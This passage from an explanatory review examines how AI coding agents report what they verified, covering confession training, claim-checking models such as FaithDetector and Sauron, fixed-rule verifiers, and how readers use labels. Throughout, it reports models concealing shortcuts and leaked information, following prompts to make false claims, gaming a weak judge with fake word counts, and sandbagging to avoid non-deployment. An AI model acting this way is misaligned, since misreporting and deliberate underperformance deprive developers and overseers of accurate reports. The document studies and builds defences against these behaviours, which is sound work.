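Anthropic says prompts written for Fable 5 should perform well on Fable 5.1 without changes, but it doesn't give a measured effect for any of these reporting instructions. Its general guide, *Prompting best practices*, advises developers to re-check a technique measured on one model before applying it to another, and lists final reports among the topics with separate guidance for Fable 5.2.

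Anthropic advises developers who use Claude Opus 5 to remove requests for a final verification step, because the model checks its work unprompted and such requests make it check too much. Developers can probably still ask it to report which checks it ran, since that doesn't ask it to run more.

A model that follows instructions well may also follow instructions to mislead. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows system prompts that ask it to make claims it knows are false. A company that told its agent to reassure customers could therefore get a less honest report than one that gave no instruction.

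### Asking after the work is finished

One test in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card compares instructions given in advance with a question asked afterwards. Claude solved problems using read-only access to internal systems, which the testers had set up so that the answers could easily leak. Even when instructed in the system prompt to report any leaked information, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of episodes. But when asked directly in a follow-up message, Claude models admitted having seen the leaked information in the vast majority of cases.

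When the prompt described using leaked information as "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention doing so in its final explanation. This is a reason to give labels neutral names such as "unverified", which describes the state of a claim, rather than names like "skipped" or "cut corners", which imply that the agent did something wrong.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, so each of the 55 passes meant that the agent had taken a shortcut. Ghosh then gave the same model the whole conversation, without tools, and asked it to write a final report for the user covering "what you changed, why, and anything they should know".

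| Model | Passes by shortcut | Named the shortcut when asked for a report | Named it unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 47 | 47 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Sonnet and Opus named the shortcut in none of 52 cases before Ghosh asked for a report, and in all 52 afterwards. The two models had mostly written no visible text while they worked, and each session ended as soon as the agent's submission passed, so there was no closing report in which they could have concealed the shortcut. The counts show that asking for a report brings out a shortcut that would otherwise go unmentioned, but not what the models would have written in the closing message that a coding agent normally produces without being asked.

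Disclosure was also fairly easy in this experiment, because each agent had one deliberate act to disclose, had the whole conversation available, and was asked what it had changed. The reports were free prose, so the counts are weak evidence of whether the same models would correctly label each of a dozen claims. With 55 cases, the true disclosure rate could be as low as about 93%.

### When training rewards only the task

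How a model responds to a request to report honestly depends partly on its training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces whatever behavior earned a high reward. If the reward depends only on whether the work passes its tests, it neither encourages nor discourages an honest report.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to admit failed attempts. They then trained it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, and rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs of this training with different random choices, the share of puzzles solved ended between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

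On average, admissions fell only from 68% to 63%, and half of the runs ended above the starting level. The outcome of training therefore depended largely on chance, with no steady decline in the habit. In one test, the researchers restarted training ten times from the same saved midpoint and changed only the later randomness. Final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%, the widest spread in eight such tests.

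Asking in the prompt did not remove the variation. Feng and colleagues left out the training on admitting failure and instead prompted a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to report failures. Over eight training runs, the share of failures it admitted ranged from 6% to 63% on a conservative measure, although the share of puzzles it solved also varied widely, from 30% to 62%. A reporting instruction that works well on one version of a model may therefore work badly on the next, even if the company trained both the same way. However, all of these experiments used controlled tasks, and smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show such a large spread.

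An explicit rule made a behaviour much more stable. The researchers taught a model to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without specifying when to use it, and after training its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When they taught the model to use the phrase after one marker in the prompt and omit it after another, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A rule such as "every claim needs a label" might survive training better than a general habit of honesty, though the researchers didn't test this.

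The researchers also narrowed the spread by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. In the small model's Countdown runs, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089, though the model solved fewer puzzles. This penalty preserves whatever reporting habit the model starts with. The researchers note that the most direct way to preserve honest reporting is to reward it.

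### Confessions: a second report with its own reward

OpenAI tried this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a confession as a second output, separate from the model's answer to the user, in which the model reports how well it complied with its instructions. The training works as follows:

1. The model receives a task and produces an answer.
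2. The training procedure scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and so on, and applies that reward to the answer.
3. A system message asks the model for a confession about the answer it has just given.
4. The model writes a structured report. It lists every explicit or implicit instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether the answer satisfied each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
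5. A separate judge, which is also a model, scores only this report. It considers whether the list of objectives is complete, whether the analysis is accurate, and whether the report covers the uncertainties.
6. The training procedure applies the judge's score to the confession alone.

In the export example, a confession might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Objective: the export finishes within ten minutes | Not shown. One run took 6 minutes on a 10,000-row copy, and no run used the production data |
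| Objective: the existing tests still pass | Complied. 42 unit tests pass on the final version |
| Objective: nothing else that uses the database breaks | Not known. The answer removed a column without a search for other services that read it |
| Uncertainty | The request doesn't specify whether the ten minutes include the upload |

This contains nearly everything in the labelled report, but a confession starts from the user's objectives, while labels start from the agent's claims. A confession can therefore expose an omission, such as a requirement that the agent never mentioned, and labels can expose an unsupported statement that doesn't correspond to any objective, such as a wrong explanation of why the old export was slow.

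OpenAI rewards the answer and the confession separately because a single reward can penalise honesty. Suppose raters give 8 points to a report that sounds finished and 6 to one that admits a missing test. Training on that score alone would favour leaving the admission out. With separate rewards, the answer keeps its 8 points and the confession earns its own reward for mentioning the missing test. The confession reward isn't used to train the answer, so training doesn't reward the model for misbehaving in order to have something to confess.

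A confession therefore reveals that an answer is misleading but doesn't correct it. OpenAI observed models admitting bad behaviour in the confession even when they had hidden it in the main answer. A developer who sees only the main answer would still be misled, so the software has to show them the confession. If the company then trains on users' ratings of confessions, users who dislike bad news would bring back the incentive that the separate reward was meant to remove.

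### How often the model failed to confess

OpenAI tested the trained model on datasets meant to make it scheme, hack the scoring system, break instructions and invent facts. Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model failed to comply and then did not confess was 4.4%.

This is a share of all test cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of misbehaviour left unconfessed is higher and depends on how often the model misbehaved:

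| Share of cases with misbehaviour (invented) | Share of that misbehaviour left unconfessed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 8.8% |

In the earlier audit's terms, the confessions' recall could be anywhere from 56% to 91% in these examples. The announcement describes the model as very likely to confess when it misbehaves, which would fit the lower rows better than the top one.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions from before and after training, using a newer and somewhat improved training run. They gave a separate judge a definition of the bad behaviour in each test and had it classify how the confession treated that behaviour. The best result was a confession that named the behaviour and admitted that it had caused the model to fail an objective. A confession could also mention the behaviour elsewhere, express uncertainty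 about whether it had occurred, leave it out, or deny it.

Training made little difference when the model had not behaved badly, because the untrained model already tended, correctly, to claim good behaviour or not raise the subject. When the model had behaved badly, training made it significantly more likely to admit that it had failed an objective instead of being unsure. Some of the trained model's honesty therefore existed before training, and a direct request brought it out, as in Ghosh's experiment.

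Most tests showed more full admissions after training, but one on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) showed an apparent decline. In that test, the model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues found that most of the missed cases were borderline. In these, the model admitted submitting incorrect answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. An agent could similarly report that it had skipped the slow tests without admitting that it expected them to fail. The label "unverified" would be accurate, but the reader would still lack the most useful information.

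### Is honesty the easiest way to earn the reward?

The judge doesn't know for certain whether the model complied, so a model might learn to deceive the judge as well. But Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth in a confession is usually easier than lying convincingly.

One example is a hard coding task on which the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the scoring system, so tricking it is the better strategy for the main reward. The confession is rewarded separately. Even if the model could also trick the confession judge half the time, it would earn more by admitting the trick, as long as the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time. An admission is easy to write because the model can point to what it did, and easy to check because the judge only has to look there.

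In general, honesty pays if h > d, where h is the probability that the judge rewards an honest admission and d is the probability that it rewards a denial. The difficulty of the task doesn't affect h much, which is why the argument can hold even for tasks that the model can't do. But d depends on whether the judge can see through a denial, and that varies from one kind of mistake to another:

| What the agent did in the export job | Can the judge check an admission? | Can the judge catch a denial? |
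|---|---|---|
| Reported passing tests without running any | Yes, the log has no test run | Yes, from the same log |
| Removed the column without looking for other services that read it | Yes, the log has no search | Only if the judge thinks of that risk itself |
| Misread the ten minutes as excluding the upload | The agent has nothing to admit, because it doesn't know | Only if the judge reads the request differently |

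The argument is strongest for false claims about actions, because the work record shows whether they are true. For the removed column, an admission would probably earn the reward, but so might a confession that never mentions the column, in which case the reward gives the model little reason to admit the removal. The judge also scores the list of objectives for completeness, but this helps only if the judge can identify objectives missing from the list.

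OpenAI ran an experiment that supports the argument, deliberately using a weaker model to judge both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter from a chef who tries a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The weak judge was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. The weak judge gave the answers rising scores, while a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse.

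The confessions improved over the same training run. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied. Barak and colleagues report that accuracy was also high where it had complied, so it wasn't just confessing every time.

The result is good evidence that an imperfect judge doesn't necessarily teach a model to hide its mistakes. But a wrong word count is among the easiest faults to admit and check, since even a poor counter can count one sentence that someone points out. The experiment doesn't show what a model would learn if the judge couldn't confirm an admission, or if a denial were just as believable. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with limited computation and data, and doesn't yet know whether the honesty will hold in larger training runs.

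### Mistakes the model doesn't know about

A model can't confess an error that it hasn't recognised. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The company presents this as reassuring, because it suggests that the model rarely set out to mislead. But an honest oversight can harm a developer who relies on the report as much as a lie can. Many of the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues collected may have been such oversights.

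A related limit, according to Barak and colleagues, is that a confession has a fixed structure, so it may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, has no fixed topic and can reveal such problems. In an early comparison, a monitoring model that read the confession often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though in some tests the confession improved the monitor's results. Many of the tests in this comparison weren't ideal for confessions because they measured whether a hint had influenced an answer instead of detecting wrongdoing.

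In reply, the researchers point out that the confession comes from the same model that did the work. The model can draw on everything it computed while producing the answer, including reasoning it never wrote down, which an outside reader of the log can't see. OpenAI also found that confessions remained effective when the model produced its answer without any chain of thought. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested how much this access helps. They propose comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's work.

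### False confessions and an imperfect judge

A model can also confess to something it didn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself. The model confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the 40 questions about each trait, while two Qwen models confessed on at most 2.5%. Some of the Llama confessions may have been partly true, because a model can invent citations without special training. The questions were also about general traits rather than a particular piece of work with a log. Still, a confession needs checking like any other claim, and how much checking it needs depends on the model.

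In confession training, the judge should penalise false admissions because it scores the accuracy of the analysis. But the judge can make the same mistakes as the model. If the export timer stopped too early, the log would show 6 minutes to both, and a confession that wrongly reported full compliance would earn the reward.

OpenAI considers it an advantage that the judge doesn't need the right answer for each task, because the company could then add confession training to ordinary training tasks, including coding, instead of limiting it to special honesty tests. Models would then be less likely to learn to be candid only when a situation looks like a safety test.

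When the training starts could matter too. Feng and colleagues found that a direct reward could increase or restore reporting as long as the model still sometimes reported its failures. Once admissions had disappeared from a model's outputs, the reward had nothing to reinforce. A system message that always asks for a confession guarantees a report, but if every report claims full compliance, the judge never gets an honest admission to reward. This suggests adding the confession reward early, before long training on tasks alone, although Feng and colleagues studied their own small models and did not replicate OpenAI's method.

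*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises a different concern about OpenAI's method, which rewards the answer and the confession separately but uses the same model weights to produce both. Training for honesty could therefore, in theory, affect how well the model does the task. The paper instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is inactive while the main model works. Training the adapter can't change the main model's behaviour, so it also can't make the ordinary answers more honest, as confession training might. OpenAI's published results don't establish whether confession training has this effect, and there appears to be no independent replication that could settle the question.

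## Who should assign the label?

Training may make an agent more honest about its work, but an agent that labels its own claims is still judging its own work. A second model could label the claims instead by comparing the report with the work record. So could a fixed rule, which is a short program that applies the same test to every record without using a model.

### Declared, inferred and instrumented links

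Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on recording what agents do. They treat an agent's run as a network of links, such as the link between a command and its output, or between an output and a claim that relies on it. They sort the links by origin:

- The surrounding software writes an *instrumented* link as the event happens, and anyone can recover it from the log alone.
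- A model or a person adds an *inferred* link afterwards, by judgement.
- The agent itself asserts a *declared* link, for example by attaching a citation to a sentence.

Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, because a citation may not support the sentence it follows. They put an agent's written reasoning in the same group, since a model can name a source it didn't use. Under this scheme, an agent's own basis labels are declared and a second model's labels are inferred. A fixed rule uses instrumented links.

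However, it takes judgement to decide whether logged output supports a claim, such as whether a test command printing "42 passed" supports "the export is correct". The label "tested" depends on that decision, so even a fixed rule for assigning it contains some judgement. The programmer makes that judgement in advance, for example by deciding that a run of the project's test command supports the claim "the tests pass".

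Wang and colleagues warn against reporting a single accuracy figure for a record that mixes logged links with judgements. For the same reason, a report should probably show who assigned each label, so that readers can tell whether a "tested" label comes from the log or from the agent.

### The agent's own labels

The agent is the best source of "assumed" labels, because the work record may not show what the agent assumed. A second model would have to guess, and a rule could check only for assumptions that someone had foreseen. An agent also has little reason to invent an assumption, since admitting one makes the work look less finished.

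"Tested" labels make the work look better, so they are the ones that most need a labeller other than the agent.

### FaithDetector, a second model that reads the record

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to find the kinds of unfaithful claim that they had seen in disputes between users and coding agents. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and works as follows:

1. It receives the agent's complete report and the relevant part of the work record from before the report. It sees nothing that happened afterwards, such as a user's complaint.
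2. It picks out the claims that it can check.
3. It compares each claim with the record, looking for misreported observations, evidence from the wrong place or version, overstated success and faulty explanations.
4. It returns a verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful", with an excerpt, the evidence and a reason.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records with only the request "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods against their own annotations of 2,356 claims. With 484 unfaithful claims among them, the published rates give the counts in the last three rows:

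| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so the much larger group of faithful claims doesn't dominate the result. Missed unfaithful claims probably matter more to a reader. Among the claims FaithDetector left unflagged, about one in thirty was unfaithful, compared with one in ten for the plain request.

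In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls. The code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, but the plain request turned up no clear problem. Fixed rules would probably have missed it too, unless one covered scrolling.

The comparison can't show which part of FaithDetector explains the difference in results. It had a list of known errors to look for and gave a verdict on each claim, whereas a model asked whether it can find "any" unfaithful claims may stop after a few. The researchers also wrote both the taxonomy and the annotations, so the detector and the annotations may share mistakes. Claude Code produced most of the sessions in this collection, so in most of the test one company's model was checking another's. A model might judge reports from its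 own family more leniently.

A verdict of "faithful" also doesn't show the basis for a claim, because it could apply to a result that the agent tested or to an assumption that it disclosed. If a report already had labels, the detector could be used to answer a narrower question, such as whether the record contains a check that justifies "tested". The researchers haven't tried this.

### When labellers disagree about support

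The `npm install` case shows why careful labellers can disagree. FaithDetector flagged the claim that the command had generated a file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The claim passed under the plain request, and the researchers also accepted it, so they counted the flag as a false alarm.

The disagreement was about whether a tool's normal behaviour counts as support. Accepting it keeps trivial warnings out of a report, but normal behaviour depends on settings, and a project can configure npm not to write this file. Anyone who writes a fixed rule has to decide in advance whether a successful install is enough or the file must be checked afterwards. The agent could find out whether the file exists in a second by listing the directory.

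### Fixed rules

A fixed rule for the claim "42 unit tests pass" could work like this:

1. Find the last edit to the code.
2. Find a run of the project's test command after that edit.
3. Confirm that the test program recorded 42 passes and no failures.
4. Label the claim "tested" if all of this holds, and "unverified" if it doesn't.

In the third step, the rule should use a results file from the test program instead of the text the agent kept. In the Biome case, the agent kept only one line of the output. The command's exit status, a number that signals success or failure, can also mislead, because if the agent passes the output through another program to shorten it, the shell normally returns that program's status instead. The agent should not be able to edit the results either. Wang and colleagues found no mention of protection against tampering in the descriptions of the logging systems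 they reviewed.

*OpenComputer* (2026) offers some evidence that a good rule can judge results more accurately than a model. It compared both methods with human judgments of 120 completed tasks from agents that operate desktop software. A hard-coded verifier, which inspects the application's state after the run, matched the human verdict on 113 tasks. A model that read the agent's steps and selected screenshots matched it on 95. The gap on individual checklist items was only about five points (97.3% against 92.2%), but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. Part of the verifier's advantage came from reading the application's data directly, while the model had only the steps and screenshots.

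A badly written rule makes the same mistake every time. For example, the audit by Lei and Lei marked fixes as failed even though their code existed.

Someone also has to decide which claims a rule can settle. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can make that decision. Four models sorted 832 conditions into those that a fixed check could settle and those that needed judgement. For example, a program can check whether a firm sent a disclosure within three days, but not whether the disclosure is adequate. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases (a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99) but much less on conditions from regulations (0.20 to 0.50).

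On a set of rules for an AI agent, all four models erred towards trusting a program, wrongly saying that a fixed check would do for between 29% and 71% of the conditions that needed judgement, depending on the model. Rhodes suggests that these conditions sound mechanical because they name data fields such as `customer_consent_logged`. Only 24 conditions needed judgement, a model assigned the reference answers, and the four models included older ones such as GPT-4o. Still, a model could make the same mistake with the claim "the export takes 6 minutes". A program can compare the number with a log, but someone has to judge whether the timer covered the whole job.

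Rhodes's remedy is to use the models' agreement only to nominate a condition, then test the program written for it. The program must read only fields that the agent can't write. Its answer must change when those fields change, and must stay the same when someone merely rewords the record. These tests reject most of the conditions the models wrongly nominate, but also some that a program could have handled.

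### Rules combined with a model

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Sauron that combines both methods. Sauron grades an agent's work against a list of criteria rather than labelling the agent's report directly, but its way of handling evidence would suit a labeller.

One model investigates the work record and the final state of the files and data. Whenever it wants to rely on a fact, it must submit a claim with an evidence type and a source location. In one example, an agent had to update a household budget:

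| Claim | Evidence type | How Sauron checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The house-fund goal is $20,000 | A value in the stored data | It compares the claim with the stored value mechanically |
| The report attributes February overspending to one-off Amazon purchases | The content of a document | A separate model call sees only the claim and the cited passage |
| The agent emailed the report | A source that Sauron can't retrieve | It rejects the claim and gives the reason |

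The separate checker can't see the investigator's reasoning, so a plausible argument should be less likely to sway it. The investigator can revise and resubmit a rejected claim. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and it saves a receipt listing those claims.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 recorded runs of a personal-assistant agent, for which people had graded 2,586 criteria. Sauron reached an F1 score of 0.96 at finding unmet criteria. Gandalf, the strongest of four rival systems, reached 0.92 with the same underlying model. Grading with Sauron cost about $3 per run, 23% less than with Gandalf.

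In another test, the researchers planted faults in recorded runs, for example by deleting a successful tool call from the record or adding a claim to the final response that the agent had done something it hadn't. Each of the 637 faulty runs had a matching clean one. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. Autorubric, which normally judges from the agent's final response alone, detected 51% and wrongly flagged 68%, which is worse than guessing. When given the full record, it detected 84% and wrongly flagged 13%. A labeller that reads only the report is therefore of little use, but access to the record doesn't guarantee good labels.

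The researchers then tested Sauron with parts switched off. Removing the work record lowered the F1 score by 0.15, and removing the separate checker lowered it by 0.03. Sending exact claims to that checker instead of comparing them mechanically made no difference, partly because exact claims were rare in this test. This is consistent with *OpenComputer*, since Sauron's checker sees the exact stored value and the model in *OpenComputer* saw screenshots. Mechanical comparison still has an advantage that the score doesn't capture, because persuasive wording has no effect on a comparison of two numbers. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written by the agent could mislead a model-based check.

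Sauron disagreed with the human graders on 65 criteria, and in 48 of them it read the criterion more strictly. In all but three, they disagreed about how to read the criterion, not about what the evidence showed. The `npm install` case is similar. Once labellers can see the same record, their remaining disagreements may be mostly about standards, and a team can settle those by writing its standards down.

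Sauron treats a criterion as unmet if it runs out of time before finding enough evidence, though it flags these cases. A basis label should distinguish "we found no check" from "the claim is false". *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system closer to this, which returns its checks, their sources and a list of what it couldn't resolve. In a labelled report, the unresolved items would be the "unverified" claims.

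### Tying a finding to a line of code

*Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of agents that turn a dataset into a news article. The analysis agent stores each finding with the script that produced it. At the end, an Inspector agent splits the page into pieces, such as a sentence or a chart, and links each piece to a line of code or an outside source.

The two kinds of link correspond roughly to "tested" and "assumed". One article about the 2026 World Cup found that about four in ten matches were at venues that FIFPRO, the international players' union, considers at extremely high risk from heat. The system can calculate the share of matches, so a script supports that part. It took the risk ratings from FIFPRO without measuring any heat itself.

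Across 18 machine-written articles, 93% of the claims had a link that an independent checking agent could follow. For human-written articles on the same data, the figure was 25%, but those articles came without code, and the checker received the full trail of evidence only for the machine-written ones. Lin and colleagues stress that the figure measures whether a claim has a trail of evidence, not whether it is correct. For example, a link can work even if the script it leads to adds up the wrong column.

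### When the tool's own text is incomplete

All three labellers depend on what the tools print. *Who Verifies the Tools?* measured what happens when that text leaves something out. The study used a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. Three models answered questions from tool results with either misleading or clear wording, and the researchers counted answers that claimed too much:

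| What the misleading text left out | Overclaims with misleading text | Overclaims with clear text |
|---|---|---|
| That the tool had searched only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| That more results existed than it listed | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which of two numbering systems an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The researchers also wrote one false answer for each case and asked three models whether the tool's text supported it. For the first three kinds of omission, the models accepted the false answer all 90 times with the misleading text and none of the 90 times with the clear text. The models that approved the answer "exactly 20 documents" had read the text correctly, but the archive held 4,772.

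Asking verifiers whether an answer was correct, rather than whether it was supported, didn't help by itself. In a further test with 46 false answers that agents had written, verifiers who saw only the tool's text accepted the answer 88 of 92 times when asked about support and 90 of 92 times when asked about correctness. When they were also given the missing facts, they still accepted it 56 of 92 times when asked about support, but rejected it all 92 times when asked about correctness.

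A fixed rule that looked for "20" in the tool's output would also have approved the false answer, though the study didn't test one.

The researchers chose cases with known defects, so the percentages don't show how often tools mislead agents. The clear text also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, and the agents couldn't make further searches. Clear text helped little with the confused identifiers, and the study recommends having software check identifiers instead.

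A labeller can get past this limit by reading the tool's code. The study gave two coding agents the archive's source code and a short prompt asking them to compare what each tool did with what it printed. Both found the two defects that were live at the time, and together they reported twelve more. The prompt's author already knew about the original defects, so this was an easy test. A team needs to check a tool only when it changes, which is much less work than checking every report that relies on it.

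### The export example

In the example of the nightly export, the three labellers could settle different claims:

| Claim | The agent | A second model | A fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 unit tests pass | Can label it, but the reader has to trust the agent | Can confirm it from the record | Can settle it |
| The export takes 6 minutes on a 10,000-row copy | Can state what it timed | Can judge whether the timing covered the whole job, if the script is in the record | Can match the number to the output |
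| No other service reads the removed column | Can disclose the assumption | Can confirm that nobody checked | Can find that nobody searched other code, if someone wrote a rule for it |
| The export will finish within ten minutes on 3 million rows | Can say that it hasn't tried | Can confirm that no run used the full data | Can leave it "unverified" by default |

The rule should label the unit tests, because it takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. The running time needs a rule to match the number and a second model to judge what the number covers. If an outside timer stopped too early and its output didn't show this, all three would label the 6 minutes as tested. To catch the error, someone would have to read the timer's code or check when the finished file appeared.

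If the labellers disagree, the report can show the weaker label and the reason for it, such as "unverified: 42 tests passed before the last change to the query".

None of the three can determine whether another service reads the column. FaithDetector checks only the claims in a report, so it has nothing to flag if the report never mentions the column. A rule can help with this risk. Whenever the record shows that a change removes a database column, the software could add the line "Assumed: nothing else reads `region_code`" to the report, even if the agent hadn't thought of it.

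## Do people read the labels and act on them?

Yang and colleagues didn't test whether better-evidenced reports change readers' decisions, and no later trial with human readers appears to have done so. *VeeReview* (2026), which comes close to the question, compared 1,454 pairs of pull requests from 741 projects, one in each pair by an agent and the other by a person, and looked for evidence that someone had verified each change. Agents' pull requests lacked such evidence less often than people's, by 3 to 13 percentage points depending on the kind of evidence. But a language model did most of the judging, and the researchers couldn't yet validate its judgements. The study also leaves open whether missing evidence leads to more review work or later defects.

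The most closely related experiments involve chatbots and data extraction, and they measure different outcomes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews how people use AI advice, focusing on chatbots that companies offer to customers, patients or staff. It distinguishes three of these outcomes. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, verification means checking it against another source, and reliance means letting it affect a decision.

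The export report includes the line "Unverified: running time on the 3 million production rows". A developer who reads it and realises that the job could be slow is sceptical. Running the export on a full-size copy is verification, and switching tonight's export to the new version is reliance. A developer can doubt the claim and switch anyway because of a deadline, or skip the check and still refuse to switch. They can also check and miss the problem, for example because the copy sits on a faster machine, so Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification.

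Most research measures only reliance. All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, while six of them examine verification and two examine scepticism. When a warning makes people rely less on an AI, researchers often can't tell whether those people checked the answer or just liked it less.

### How people check an agent's work now

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof and skimmed the agent's summary. They also judged finished work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in the programming language Go after knowing the language for a month, and said the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed.

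These shortcuts could make labels more or less effective. Developers who skim summaries will probably see a short label near the top. But a developer who already treats passing tests as proof may stop checking at the word "tested", whatever scope the agent has written beside it. One developer preferred reviewing test results to reading the code, and another would treat the code as a black box if people had carefully reviewed the test cases. How well either approach works depends on what the tests cover.

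Developers also put in more effort when the stakes were higher. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while the developer who approved every line did so because colleagues would need answers about exactly how the code worked. After each fix, the developers felt they had to review the whole change again, which added to the burden. A report that listed which earlier checks still applied to the new version could spare them some of that work.

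People outside software describe similar habits. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of interviews with 129 people who had signed up for its AI courses, 94 of whom completed the interview. Fifty-one percent described checking Claude's work against something external, such as source documents, tests, another person or a second AI. Among the 62 who named an obstacle, the most common was a lack of expertise in the subject, though Anthropic had expected it to be time pressure. In 18 accounts someone had missed an error, and half of those people said they had since changed how they work, for example by making Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation.

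These interviewees were volunteers, mostly experienced users, describing their own behaviour to a version of Claude, so the figures don't show how common each habit is. Still, both sets of interviews suggest that some readers wouldn't know what to do about "unverified". A label that names the missing check, such as "run the export on a full copy of the production data", would help them more than the word alone.

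The Anthropic participants rated their confidence in judging whether work was complete at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for knowing when to check it. Labels help little with judging completeness, because an agent can label only the claims it makes.

People also seem to check less diligently when measured than they say they do. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI chatbots at least monthly. About 95% said they sometimes verified the answers, but only 14 people said they always did. Reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common methods.

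*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages where Google showed an AI Overview, a generated summary with cited sources. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people opened references more often, but still rarely. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 12% for clicks and 22% for hovering over a reference to see a preview. Users remained highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

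The survey and the measurements can both be right, since someone who checks one answer in fifty does sometimes verify. Many searches also matter too little to justify opening a source. But at these rates, if an agent puts the row count behind a link in the evidence field of a labelled report, many readers will never see it.

### What readers believe when they see a label

Warren and colleagues also ran the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 participants. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with no indicator, with source icons, or with one of four displays of high or low confidence: a label, a percentage, a speech bubble, or sources combined with wording such as "Plant experts agree".

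People shown a high-confidence display rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and people shown a low-confidence display rated it at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also received ratings of 3.77 and 3.62, so a low-confidence mark lowered belief about as much as an actual error did, though both effects were small. Differences between the kinds of indicator were also small, and they disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no indicator.

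Participants judged a screenshot and had nothing to check or decide, so the result covers only their beliefs, not their actions. It is also about confidence labels, and "low confidence" doesn't tell a reader what to do next. A label like "Unverified: no run on the full data" might have a larger effect because it identifies a specific gap, but nobody has measured that.

The eight interviews that preceded the experiment are more relevant to basis labels. Some participants took a confidence figure to be the probability that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One participant read a confidence label as a basis label, believing that a very confident AI had already done the checking ("okay, you double-checked, you verified"), and concluded that further checking was unnecessary.

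"Tested" names an action, so it should be harder to misread in this way, though a reader can still take it to mean "true".

People's preferences are also a poor guide to how labels affect them. Most interviewees preferred percentages to words such as "high confidence", but in the experiment the percentage produced the lowest trust and the verbal label the highest. Lower trust isn't necessarily worse, since half of the answers were wrong.

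When participants found out whether the answer was right, those who had seen high confidence lost more trust than those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that a confident error damages trust more than a hesitant correct answer. By analogy, one false "tested" may reduce a reader's trust in an agent more than several needless uses of "unverified". The interviewees expected to react that way, and one said they would probably stop using AI.

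### Labels can take the place of checking

A label that makes readers feel informed may also make them check less. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people who did not work in medicine to answer eight hard medical questions with help from a language model. Everyone saw the same model answers, half of which were wrong, and could open the links in them or search the web before deciding.

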